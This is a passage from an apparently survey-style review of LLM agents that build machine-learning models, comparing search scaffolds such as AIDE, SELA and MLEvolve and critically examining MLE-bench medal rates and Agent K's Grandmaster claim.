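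| Version | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, ten rounds, with retrieval | 52.4 | |
| One round only | 18.7 | −33.7 |
| Without retrieval | 41.2 | −11.2 |
| Three specialised agents | 44.1 | −8.3 |
| With a written plan | 53.1 | +0.7 |
| With a log of past experiments | 53.8 | +1.4 |
| Team, plan and log together | 43.1 | −9.3 |

The team had an Explorer to analyse the data, a Builder to write the code and an Evaluator to check it. It also scored about nine points lower than a single agent when both had only three or five rounds, and 8.5 points lower on 25 active competitions. The small gains from the plan and the log could easily be due to chance.

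Revising the program improved results the most, but ten rounds of revision used eight times as many tokens as one, so the gain reflects both feedback and extra attempts. The benefit of retrieval is also hard to interpret because winning solutions to many of these old competitions are public, and an agent may have retrieved one for the task it was working on.

The study tested only one kind of team, and some of its other figures look doubtful. For example, it reports that AutoKaggle, using GPT-4o, won medals in 43% of MLE-bench competitions, but AutoKaggle rarely produced valid results in Fang and colleagues' tests. The direction of the study's results is more credible than their exact size.

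Two other papers support parts of this account. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) tested an agent called ML-Master 2.0 without the strategies it had learned from similar past tasks. The agent won medals in 12 of 22 competitions instead of 16, though each version ran only once. *Agent That Matters* used short programming exercises to measure what each role contributed in MetaGPT, a system modelled on a software company. The product manager was essential, while the quality-assurance engineer added almost nothing or did harm. AutoKaggle's unit tests may have helped more because running code reveals new facts about it, whereas a reviewing agent may only reread what another agent wrote.

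### Teams and stronger models

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs across several applications and found that the advantage of using multiple agents shrinks as language models improve. Newer models can keep track of long tasks and use tools without help, which removes much of the original reason for dividing the work.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found the same on office software tasks. Adding a separate planner helped weaker models a little, but Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% of tasks without one and 78.8% with one, and the single agent was cheaper. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared the two designs on questions that require combining several facts, giving both the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agent matched or beat five kinds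 of team, except when it had trouble using a long input.

Teams can still make sense when the available models are small. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* that teams of small models could outperform a much larger model working alone, even when the larger model had the same kind of tools. Most of the benefit came from a capable coordinator. Letting the other agents reason at length helped little or made the results worse. None of these four papers focuses on building machine-learning models, so they are indirect evidence about systems like AutoKaggle.

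Even if one agent is enough, the scaffold around it matters. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found that the same language model could perform very differently in different scaffolds. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an agent that improves advertising models in five stages. It argues that reliability depends more on tested tools, sound statistics and recovery from infrastructure faults than on the language model's reasoning. The developers are judging their own system, but their claim is consistent with the large effect of AutoKaggle's unit tests.

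Fixed stages have also drawn criticism. *AutoMind* (2025) criticised earlier agents for relying on predefined workflows and instead adapted its way of coding to the task. In the tests on machine and battery records, *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* found that whose plan an agent followed made little difference if the plan was written before anyone had seen the data. The strongest agents learned more from the data as they worked than the others did, which favours short cycles of testing and revision over a detailed plan at the start.

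## Searching over whole programs

The staged systems build a program piece by piece, and several of them stop once it works. AIDE, which Weco AI released in April 2024, treats each complete training script as one candidate among many. It writes a script, runs it, records the validation score, and chooses which of its scripts to change next.

### AIDE's algorithm

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, state the task as an optimisation problem:

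$$s^* = \underset{s \in \mathcal{S}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ h(s).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible solutions, such as Python scripts, and $h(s)$ is the score of script $s$, for example its validation accuracy. The formula closely resembles the one behind Auto-WEKA, with a script in place of an algorithm and its settings.

AIDE stores its scripts in a tree, $T$. Each node is a script with its score, and each edge leads from a script to a changed version of it. The root, $s_0$, is an empty script. The search starts there with $s = s_0$, and each step $n$ has four parts:

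1. The language model writes a new script, $s_n = f(s, \Sigma(T_{n-1}))$, from the base script $s$ and a summary $\Sigma$ of the tree so far.
2. The scaffold runs the new script and records its score, $v_n = h(s_n)$.
3. The scaffold adds the script and its score to the tree, with an edge from $s$, which gives $T_n$.
4. A search rule, $\pi$, picks the next base script, $s = \pi(T_n)$.

After $N$ steps, AIDE returns the script with the highest score.

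The search rule is a few lines of ordinary code. If the tree has fewer initial drafts than the user wants, the rule picks the empty root, and the language model outlines a short plan and writes a program from scratch. Once there are enough drafts, if a script has crashed, the rule picks that script for debugging, up to a limit on consecutive repairs. Otherwise it picks the working script with the best score, and the language model tries to improve it.

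Each improvement must be exactly one change, such as a different optimiser or a new feature. If a script changed the features, the model and the learning rate together and its score fell, nobody could tell which change lowered it. With one change at a time, the difference between a script's score and its parent's estimates that change's effect.

The summary lists what AIDE has tried, how each attempt scored, the hyperparameter settings, and useful hints from error messages, but leaves out the full logs. Every prompt also includes a short preview of the data, including details such as the column names and the number of rows.

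### A tree of seven scripts

The table below shows how AIDE might work on the house prices if the user asked for three drafts. The validation scores are invented.

| Script | Made from | Action | Change | Validation R² (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty root | Draft | Linear regression | 0.71 |
| 2 | Empty root | Draft | Random forest | 0.80 |
| 3 | Empty root | Draft | XGBoost | Crashed |
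| 4 | Script 3 | Debug | Turn neighbourhood names into numbers | 0.82 |
| 5 | Script 4 | Improve | Add age at sale | 0.85 |
| 6 | Script 5 | Improve | Halve the learning rate | 0.84 |
| 7 | Script 5 | Improve | Predict the logarithm of the price | 0.86 |

Script 6 did worse than its parent, so AIDE goes back to script 5 for the next attempt, which drops the slower learning rate. The summary still records that halving the learning rate lowered the score, so the language model can try a different change. If the search ends here, AIDE returns script 7.

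The search never returns to the random forest in script 2, because the rule is always to improve the current leader. With age at sale and a logarithmic target, the random forest might have reached 0.88. Computer scientists call such a rule greedy. It can get stuck at a local optimum, a script that no single change improves although a better one exists elsewhere in the space. AIDE's main protection against this is the handful of different drafts at the start, but they are not always enough. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave AIDE the task of building an agent for programming contests, AIDE tended to repeat small patches instead of finding new strategies.

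The formula also assumes that $h$ measures every script in the same way, but in practice each script contains its own validation code. If script 5 held out easier rows for validation than script 7, their scores of 0.85 and 0.86 would not be comparable, and AIDE could build on the worse script.

### AIDE against people on Kaggle

Jiang's team first tested AIDE on 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data, using GPT-4 Turbo. They submitted its predictions by hand in February 2024 and compared the scores with the leaderboards.

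| Entrant | Human entrants beaten, on average | Competitions above the human median |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 51% | 8 of 16 |
| A person using ChatGPT | 41% | 3 of 16 |
| H2O AutoML | 35% | 3 of 16 |
| AutoGPT | 32% | 0 of 16 |

AIDE beat between 13% and 92% of entrants, depending on the competition, with its best result in one on bicycle rentals. On a larger set of 63 competitions, it beat an estimated 48% of entrants on average. The language model cost less than $1.50 for most tasks.

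The baselines were weak, however. H2O, a classical AutoML system, had only 600 seconds to search, whereas AutoGluon had four hours when it beat almost all participants in two competitions in 2020. The person using ChatGPT stopped at the first valid submission, while AIDE kept improving its scripts after the first one that worked. The test therefore shows that AIDE could match a typical Kaggle entrant on tabular data, but not that it was better than good classical software with a reasonable time limit.

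Eleven of the 16 competitions also came from Kaggle's Playground contests, which are meant for practice. OpenAI's MLE-bench is harder and also covers images, text and audio. Jiang and colleagues report OpenAI's results for AIDE with four language models. AIDE beat the median entrant in 14% of competitions with GPT-4o, 13% with Claude 3.5, 7% with Llama 3.1 and 29% with o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

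### One growing history or many short prompts

Many agents of the time followed a design called ReAct, in which the language model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the prompt keeps a full record of both. By the seventh attempt at the house prices task, the prompt would contain all the earlier scripts, their error messages and their training logs. Jiang's team argue that this record eventually becomes too long for the model to process. The model also has to work out which attempt to return to. AIDE's prompts instead contain one script and a summary, and the scaffold keeps track of the rest.

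The summary leaves out some detail. Suppose the log for script 5 showed that validation error was still falling when training stopped. A ReAct agent could find this in its history and train for longer, but AIDE's language model would have this information only if the summary included it.

OpenAI ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds on MLE-bench. AIDE produced valid submissions in 55% of competitions, hardly more than the 52% of OpenHands (the later name of OpenDevin), but it beat the median entrant in 14% of competitions, compared with 7% for OpenHands and 2% for ResearchAgent. Tree search may explain only part of AIDE's lead, because its scaffold also keeps requesting improvements until time runs out, while the other two agents tended to stop early or struggled to refine their solutions. A simple instruction to continue might have closed some of the gap.

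### SELA's search over choices at each stage

*SELA* (Chi, Lin et al., 2024) combines a search with the stages of systems like Data Interpreter. Before the search begins, a language model reads the task description and some sample rows, then writes several suggestions for each of five stages: exploring the data, preprocessing, feature engineering, training and evaluation. For the house prices, it might suggest age at sale and floor area per room as features, and a random forest and XGBoost as models.

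These suggestions form a tree with one level per stage. One path might fill missing floor areas with the neighbourhood's median, add age at sale and train XGBoost. Data Interpreter turns the path into code, runs it and returns a validation score. SELA saves the code for each stage, so paths that start with the same choices can reuse it. This saves tokens and removes some noise, because a language model may write different code each time for the same instruction.

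A node in SELA's tree is a single choice, while a node in AIDE's is a finished script. Like classical AutoML, SELA sets its search space before it has any results, but a language model writes that space for the particular table. AIDE can come up with a new change in response to an error or a poor score.

To decide what to try, SELA uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method best known from programs that play Go. Each round starts at the root and moves down the tree, always to the child with the highest selection score. When it reaches a node with no children, it adds suggestions for the next stage below it, picks one at random and runs the experiment. The result then counts towards every node on the path, so that a feature gets credit for all the experiments that used it. The selection score $U_x$ of a node $x$ with parent $p$ is

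$$U_x = \frac{V_x}{m_x} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_p}{m_x}}.$$

Here $V_x$ is the sum of the scores of all experiments that passed through $x$, and $N_p$ is the number of experiments that passed through its parent. For a node that SELA has tried, $m_x$ is the number of experiments that passed through $x$, so the first fraction is the node's average score. The square root is large when the parent has had many experiments but $x$ has had few. The constant $c$, set to 1.4, controls the weight of the square root.

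In the usual version of this rule, called UCT, an untried node has $m_x = 0$ and hence an infinite score, so the search tries every child of a node before going deeper. SELA sets $m_x$ to 0.8 for untried nodes, so their scores are finite. Suppose a preprocessing choice has had two experiments, one of which added age at sale and scored 0.8, while floor area per room is untried. Age at sale has a selection score of 1.97 and floor area per room has 1.30, so SELA goes deeper and tests models with age at sale. If the average there stays at 0.8, floor area per room has the higher score once the preprocessing choice has had four experiments, at 1.84 compared with 1.75. Chi and colleagues wanted to reach the deeper levels early because the choice of model strongly affects the result and every experiment takes training time.

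The SELA paper tested the system on 20 tabular datasets with DeepSeek V2.5 as the language model. SELA and AIDE each had ten rounds per run. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | Average score | Best of three runs | Average rank of all runs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELA | 53.3 | 54.7 | 4.8 |
| AutoGluon | 53.2 | 53.2 (one run) | 4.4 |
| Data Interpreter | 47.4 | 50.2 | 8.8 |
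| AIDE | 47.1 | 51.8 | 7.8 |
| Auto-sklearn | 46.1 | 47.5 | 7.6 |

The paper reports that SELA won on 65% to 80% of the datasets against each rival. It beat AutoGluon on 13 of 20, but their averages are nearly equal and AutoGluon has the better rank. AutoGluon also ran only once per dataset, so comparing best runs favours SELA. SELA's lead over the other language-model agents is clearer, although ten steps is a short search for AIDE, which has to use some of them for drafts and repairs.

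For numerical targets, the score is $1/(1 + \log(1 + \text{error}))$, which changes little once errors are large. If a system's typical error on house prices grew from $25,000 to $30,000, its score would fall by less than 0.3 points out of 100. The averages therefore depend mostly on the classification datasets and on numerical targets with small values.

### What later systems changed

AIDE's design has three replaceable parts: the rule for choosing a script, the instructions for editing it, and the memory of earlier attempts. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, separated these parts in their agents, called AIRA, so that each could be changed independently. The table compares AIRA with two systems from 2026, ML-Master 2.0 and MLEvolve.

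| System | Choosing where to work next | Making the change | Memory in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Best script so far | One change, from a fixed prompt | Summary of all attempts |
| AIRA | Best script, MCTS or evolution | Simple changes first, more ambitious ones later | Only attempts from the same parent, or earlier repairs |
| ML-Master 2.0 | The language model plans several directions | Several lines of work in parallel | Current record, older summaries, lessons from other tasks |
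| MLEvolve | Tree search at first, then increasingly the best scripts | Full rewrite, one module at a time, or a small edit | Similar successes and failures from any branch |

AIRA prompts the model for simple solutions when a script has few children and more advanced ones when it has many, so that the agent tries the obvious before building something elaborate. A language model shown every earlier attempt tends to produce similar ones, so AIRA shows it only the other changes to the same parent to encourage variety. During debugging, AIRA shows the model the whole chain of repairs, which stops it from undoing a fix and then redoing it.

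Toledo's team paired these prompts with three search methods. The first is AIDE's greedy search. The second, MCTS, applies the standard UCT rule to whole scripts. The third, evolutionary search, keeps a population of scripts, picks parents with probability proportional to their scores, and either improves one parent or combines two. The new script replaces the lowest-scoring one in the population.

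The first version of ML-Master used MCTS, but ML-Master 2.0, described in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*, dropped it. The new version prompts a language model for a research plan with several directions and concrete suggestions for each. It works on them in parallel and requests a new plan when all are finished. The raw logs stay in the prompt only while their plan is active. A language model then condenses them into a short note such as "feature X is harmful". On one competition, this kept the longest prompt to about 70,000 tokens, while a full record would have exceeded 200,000. At the end of a task, the language model also extracts lessons for future tasks.

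Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed *MLEvolve* to share findings between branches of the tree. In the house-price tree, the finding that age at sale helped XGBoost never reaches the random forest branch. MLEvolve adds reference edges, which allow a new script to draw on scripts outside its own line of descent. When a branch stops improving, the language model reviews the branch's recent attempts, and later in the run it can also see the best scripts from other branches. If the whole search stalls, MLEvolve combines ideas from several branches to start a new one.

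MLEvolve starts with UCT but increasingly ignores the tree structure as the run goes on, picking from the best scripts whatever their branch, with probability proportional to one over their rank. Among three scripts, the best would get 55% of the picks, the second 27% and the third 18%. Early in a run, the work was spread over the equivalent of 4.8 equally active branches, and later over 2.8. With ordinary MCTS, the number stayed near 4.3.

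### How much the search rule matters

Running many programs and learning from the results helps. On MLE-bench's 22 easier competitions, o1-preview beat the median entrant in 14% of cases by itself and in 59% inside AIDE. But AIDE adds drafts, repairs and extra attempts as well as a rule for choosing the next script, so this comparison doesn't show whether the rule itself matters.

SELA's ablation tests the selection rule. On six small tabular datasets, Data Interpreter scored 56.4, while SELA scored 58.6 when it picked randomly from its menu and 60.9 when it picked with MCTS. About half of the gain thus came from having a menu and trying several items on it, and the rest came from choosing them with MCTS. Six small datasets are limited evidence, but the comparison is clean.

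Toledo's team found much smaller gains from changing the search method on the same 22 MLE-bench competitions. When they kept AIDE's editing prompts and replaced its greedy rule with MCTS or evolution, the results barely changed. Varying the amount of exploration in MCTS also made little difference, and removing AIDE's memory had almost no effect. The new editing prompts raised the greedy agent's medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%, and MCTS then added about two points. In longer runs, MCTS lost this lead. After about 50 hours it began to overfit its validation data, while the greedy agent kept improving for a while and reached a higher peak. Moving AIDE to the team's own computing environment, with the same language model, raised its medal rate from the 35.2% that OpenAI had measured to 45.9%, a larger effect than any of these changes.

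Many of the same researchers later qualified this finding in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), writing that noisy evaluation had confounded it. If validation scores are too unreliable to identify the better of two scripts, a more sophisticated search rule cannot help. AIRA2 scores all scripts on the same hidden rows and runs eight experiments at a time. It also replaces the fixed editing prompts with ReAct agents, which can inspect the data and debug their code before submitting a script. Each edit therefore involves a growing history again, while the scaffold still manages the search. Ablations showed that all three changes, none of which is to the search rule itself, contribute to the result.

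The strongest claim for search comes from MLEvolve. Its medal rate on the 22 competitions fell from 81.8% to 68.2%, or from 18 competitions to 15, when ordinary MCTS replaced its graph search. Both figures appear to come from single runs, and the ablation removed several features at once. According to Du and colleagues, the most important of these was the review of recent attempts within a branch, which is closer to memory than to a rule for choosing scripts.

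MLEvolve also succeeded in three fewer competitions without its memory, and ML-Master 2.0 dropped from 16 medals to 13 without its notes on earlier plans. These results seem to contradict the finding that AIDE's memory was useless. One likely reason for the difference is that AIDE's summary repeats what the search has already found, while the newer systems also use knowledge from outside the search. MLEvolve has notes on which models suit which kinds of task, and ML-Master 2.0 starts with lessons from 407 other Kaggle competitions.

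Such knowledge could include solutions to the test tasks. In *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that excluding the test competitions by name, as ML-Master 2.0 did, can still let in later editions of the same contest. They ran a stricter test, using lessons from 148 competitions that their 12 test tasks could not have influenced. The lessons improved the agent's results on all 12 tasks and more than doubled its average score, so knowledge from other tasks helps even without leaked solutions.

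*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of search rules. It gave six agents the same language model (GPT-5.4), the same code editor and 100 experiments on each of 18 research tasks, such as making a classifier more robust or more private. Each task started from working code. The table shows the average improvement on test data, as a fraction of the full range of each task's measure.

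| Agent | Search rule | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Keep a change only if it helps | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Improve the best script, repair crashes | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, without a tree | 0.132 |
| AIRA | MCTS | 0.132 |

The simplest of the six rules practically tied with the most complex. The ranking also depends heavily on two tasks. Without the continual learning task (learning new things without forgetting old ones), the top three agents all average between 0.181 and 0.184, and without the privacy task, OpenEvolve catches up with AIDE. Giving every agent the same editor may also have hurt those that normally rely on their own.

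Zou and colleagues suggest that the best rule depends on the task. A greedy search improves quickly when many small changes help, but stalls when few do, because it discards every change that doesn't raise the score immediately, including those that would have led to better results later. When they divided the tasks this way, Autoresearch ranked first of seven agents on the tasks with many opportunities and sixth on the others. One of the seven was their own agent, which starts greedily and branches out when progress stops. It had the highest average score, 0.208, but they designed it after seeing how the others had done on the same 18 tasks.

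Leaderboards cannot settle the question because the language models have changed along with the search rules. AIDE achieved a 17% medal rate on MLE-bench in 2024 using o1-preview, while *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76% with a 48-hour limit. *MARS* (2026) reports that replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro inside the AIRA scaffold raised the scaffold's medal rate on the hardest MLE-bench competitions from 20% to 31%, a bigger gain than Toledo's team got from any search rule.

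## Measuring agents against Kaggle competitors

An agent's medal rate is the share of competitions in which its test score would have earned at least a bronze medal on Kaggle, so it compares the agent with people. An earlier benchmark, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), made no such comparison. It gave agents 13 tasks, from improving an image classifier for CIFAR-10 to recent research problems. The agents followed the ReAct design and could read and edit files, run code and inspect the output. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average success rate of the seven language models, at 37.5%. Success rates ranged from 100% on some older datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle competitions.

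Each task came with a simple working program, and an agent succeeded if it improved on that program's result by at least 10%. If the program predicted house prices with an average error of $40,000, an agent that reduced the error to $36,000 would succeed, even if a competent engineer could reach $20,000. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how good the supplied program is. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), who describe this rule in *MLE-bench*, gave agents no starting program and compared their results with the leaderboards of real competitions.

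### How MLE-bench works

Chan and colleagues at OpenAI started with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They dropped the Community competitions, which get less vetting, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. At least two machine-learning engineers looked at each competition the team kept. A competition had to require modern machine-learning skills, have a clear description, use a measure the team could compute on its own machines, and have training and test data of the same kind. The final benchmark has 75 competitions, plus seven for developing agents. The tasks range from spotting cactuses in aerial photographs to finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

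The team sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. They rated 22 as low complexity (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (over ten hours). The low-complexity group also forms MLE-bench Lite. According to the benchmark's documentation, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, Lite has 158 gigabytes of data and the full set has 3.3 terabytes.

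Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, the team made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. They then compared each agent's score with the private leaderboard, which determines the final ranking on Kaggle. The score needed for a medal depends on the number of teams that entered:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
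|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 entered |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 entered |

An agent has 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 gigabytes of memory and one Nvidia A10 GPU. It must train a separate model to make the predictions, because the language model might have memorized the answers, and it may not look up other people's solutions. A server checks whether the submission has the right format but does not reveal its score. One pass through all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. Running o1-preview with AIDE used an average of 127.5 million input tokens per pass.

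### The results of October 2024

The table shows medal rates in percent. ResearchAgent is the agent from MLAgentBench. The breakdown by complexity comes from a separate table in the paper, whose totals differ from these by up to 0.7 points.

| Language model | Scaffold | All 75 | Low (Lite) | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE | 16.9 | 34.3 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 8.7 | 19.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
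| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIDE | 7.6 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 4.4 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | AIDE | 3.0 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | ResearchAgent | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The choice of scaffold made a large difference. With GPT-4o as the language model, AIDE won twice as many medals as OpenHands and about ten times as many as ResearchAgent. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview nearly doubled AIDE's medal rate.

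In tabular competitions, however, o1-preview and GPT-4o performed about the same inside AIDE, each winning medals in about 19% of attempts. Much of o1-preview's overall lead came from other kinds of data. In image classification, for example, it won medals in 18% of attempts and GPT-4o in 9%. Neither model won any medals in object detection or forecasting.

### More time and different hardware

People often have weeks or months for a Kaggle competition, while the agents had 24 hours. Chan and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-4o with AIDE 100 hours per competition and let it write ten times as many scripts. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. It won many of its medals in the first few hours and added others slowly. The count sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a medal-winning script with one that scored better only on its validation data.

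The number of GPUs had no clear effect on the medal rate, which was 9.1% with none, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. These differences are within the margin of error. The researchers read several logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second one.

GPT-4o won medals mostly where a modest model was enough, and it did not use extra time or computing power effectively, so a shortage of either was not its main problem. Chan and colleagues report that agents rarely considered how long their code would take to run, and often ran commands that used up the machine's memory or disk space. This finding may not hold for stronger models, which can plan longer training runs.

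### What a medal measures

An agent's medal on MLE-bench is not equivalent to a person's medal on Kaggle, partly because the test data usually differ. People on the leaderboard were scored on the original test sets, while agents are usually scored on rebuilt ones. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions and gold-level submissions gave results consistent with the leaderboards, so there is probably no large bias on average. Results on individual competitions are less certain because some of the rebuilt test sets are tiny. A competition on telling ships from icebergs went from about 8,400 test images to about 320, and one on scrolls has a single test sample. With so little data, luck can easily decide whether a submission wins a medal.

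Agents also have newer tools than the original entrants. Some of the competitions date from 2013, long before anyone could download today's pretrained networks for images, sound and text. o1-preview won gold in 9.4% of its attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%, although Kaggle awards far more bronzes than golds. This may be because a standard modern method could beat nearly everyone who entered some of the old competitions. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, so they rated complexity from the viewpoint of an engineer today. The agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones, which are often also harder.

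The strength of the competition varies too. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists the number of teams for eight of the competitions. Fifty teams entered one on detecting insults, so 20th place is enough for bronze. The iceberg competition had 3,330 teams, so bronze requires a place in the top 333. Some researchers prefer the percentile rank, which *AIRA₂* (2026) defines as

$$P = \frac{N - R}{N - 1} \times 100,$$

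where $N$ is the number of entries and $R$ is the agent's place among them. The last bronze medal corresponds to a percentile rank of 61 in the insults competition and 90 in the iceberg competition, but both count equally towards the medal rate.

Medal thresholds can also hide how good a model is. In the cactus competition, 150 teams have perfect scores. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that a submission with a ROC AUC of 0.99996 therefore wins no medal, although it beats 87.7% of the entries. But in a competition on predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the gold threshold is only about a tenth of the way from a trivial guess to a perfect score.

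Rankings of agents can depend on the measure used. In the *MLE-World* experiments, AIDE won gold in 11.8% of its runs and an alternative called Fusion in 5.9%, but Fusion's average percentile rank was ten points higher. Of the 31 golds the agents won in total, 17 came from a single task.

Results also depend on which competitions are selected. AIDE's developers reported that it beat half of human entrants on average, but they tested it mostly in practice competitions. Chan and colleagues estimate that the best language models available when AIDE came out would have beaten the median entrant in only about 10% of their 75 competitions.

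Some of the differences favour human competitors. Kaggle often lets people submit up to five times a day and shows them a score each time, while agents on MLE-bench never see a score on the test data. The standard is also high, since Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions.

MLE-bench is better evidence about whether agents can build a model for a well-defined task than about whether they can replace an engineer, because even a perfect comparison with Kaggle entrants would cover only part of an engineer's job. In a competition, the organiser has already defined the problem, documented the data and chosen the measure of success. With the house-price table, an engineer might first have to find out whether the company wants to predict sale prices or how long houses take to sell. Chan and colleagues note that in real research, working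 out the data and the measure is often part of the problem.

### Agent K and the Grandmaster claim

A month after MLE-bench appeared, Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues (2024) at Huawei and University College London reported in *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level* that their system, Agent K, had matched the rank of Grandmaster, the highest on Kaggle. People usually take years to reach that rank. NVIDIA describes an employee who needed four years and five gold medals to become a Grandmaster, a title held at the time by about 300 of Kaggle's 19 million members.

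Agent K needs only a competition's web address. It downloads the data and writes code to organise it, with unit tests at each stage. It then builds models, tunes them with a Bayesian optimiser, and can blend the predictions of several. It submits its predictions to Kaggle and uses the public score to choose between submissions. It stores code that worked to reuse in later competitions. The language model was Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model.

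Grosnit and colleagues based their claim on the medal count. A Grandmaster needs five gold medals, and Agent K's scores in 65 competitions were good enough for six golds, three silvers and seven bronzes. Some of these competitions do not award medals, so the researchers applied Kaggle's medal thresholds to them. They argue that this was fair because they did the same for the people in their comparison.

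Agent K's developers also calculated Elo-MMR ratings, which extend the chess rating system to contests with many players, to show that the result didn't rest on a few good scores. They rated Agent K and 5,856 people who had entered at least three of the same competitions. Agent K's rating was higher than 63% of theirs and fell within the middle half of the Grandmasters' ratings.

The test has one clear advantage over MLE-bench, because Kaggle itself graded the submissions on the original test sets. But the medals are a poor basis for the title. Two of the six golds came from Playground practice competitions. Three others came from competitions with 111, 41 and 37 teams, the smallest of which was, judging by its name, a university course project. Kaggle counts only medals from competitions that officially award them toward its title, and people often compete for prizes in those competitions.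 MLE-bench left out Community competitions because of their uneven quality.

Agent K was also scored only on the 65 competitions, out of 79, that it managed to set up and submit to. On MLE-bench, a failure to submit counts as no medal. The paper's headline success rate of 92.5% is for setting up a competition within ten attempts, and the rate for a single attempt was 71.1%. Many of the competitions had ended years earlier, so Agent K had the same advantage of newer tools as the agents on MLE-bench.

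The Elo-MMR ratings don't support the claim, because if a rating above 63% of entrants is typical of a Grandmaster, the ratings barely separate Grandmasters from other entrants in these competitions. This may be because many Grandmasters don't try very hard in practice contests.

o1-preview with AIDE averaged seven golds on MLE-bench, so by the same count it would also qualify as a Grandmaster, which takes five. Yet it beat the median entrant in only 29% of competitions. Chan and colleagues mention the five-gold requirement but don't claim the rank, because some of their competitions award no medals, their data and grading differ from Kaggle's, and the agent had newer technology than the original entrants.

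In 2025, Grosnit and colleagues revised their paper as *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance*. They removed "Grandmaster" from the title and instead compared Agent K with the median Kaggle Master, one rank lower. The new version reports nine gold, eight silver and twelve bronze medals over 81 tasks. Only four of the golds came from competitions that officially award medals, one fewer than a Kaggle Grandmaster needs.

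A live competition avoids many of these problems because everyone has the same test data, tools and deadline. In 2024, AutoGluon's assistant came tenth in Kaggle's AutoML Grand Prix, probably in large part because of the library. In March 2026, agents helped win a Playground competition on predicting which customers would leave a telephone company. The final entry combined 150 models chosen from 850, according to the winner's account, published by NVIDIA. An expert guided the agents, so the result doesn't show how well they would do alone.

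### Medal rates since 2024

The table below covers the full set of 75 competitions. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from a compilation in *Pro² Agent*.

| Year | Agent | Language model | GPU | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | A10 | 24 | 16.9% |
| 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | A100 | 12 | 29.3% |
| 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | A800 | 12 | 36.4% |
| 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A800 | 24 | 43.6% |
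| 2026 | MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | A100 | 24 | 56.0% |
| 2026 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Two 4090s | 24 | 56.4% |
| 2026 | AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | A100 | 24 | 63.1% |
| 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | H200 | 12 | 65.3% |
| 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Up to two | 24 | 70.2% |
| 2026 | AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | A100 | 24 | 70.7% |
| 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | A100 | 24 | 70.7% |
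| 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | A100 | 48 | 76.0% |

The medal rate has more than quadrupled in two years, far too large a change to come from differences in testing alone. The ranking of the best agents is much less certain, because most of them had a more powerful GPU than the A10 in the original setup, and some used half or twice the standard time.

The number of runs also differs. The 2024 result is an average of 16 runs and ScienceFlow's is an average of three, while Pro² Agent ran once at each time limit. The standard error of o1-preview's average was 1.1 points, which implies that single runs typically differed from that average by about four points. If newer agents vary as much, differences of a few points between them could be due to chance. ScienceFlow seems steadier, however. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), the agent won a medal in at least one of its three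 runs in 54 competitions (72.0%), barely more than its average for a single run.
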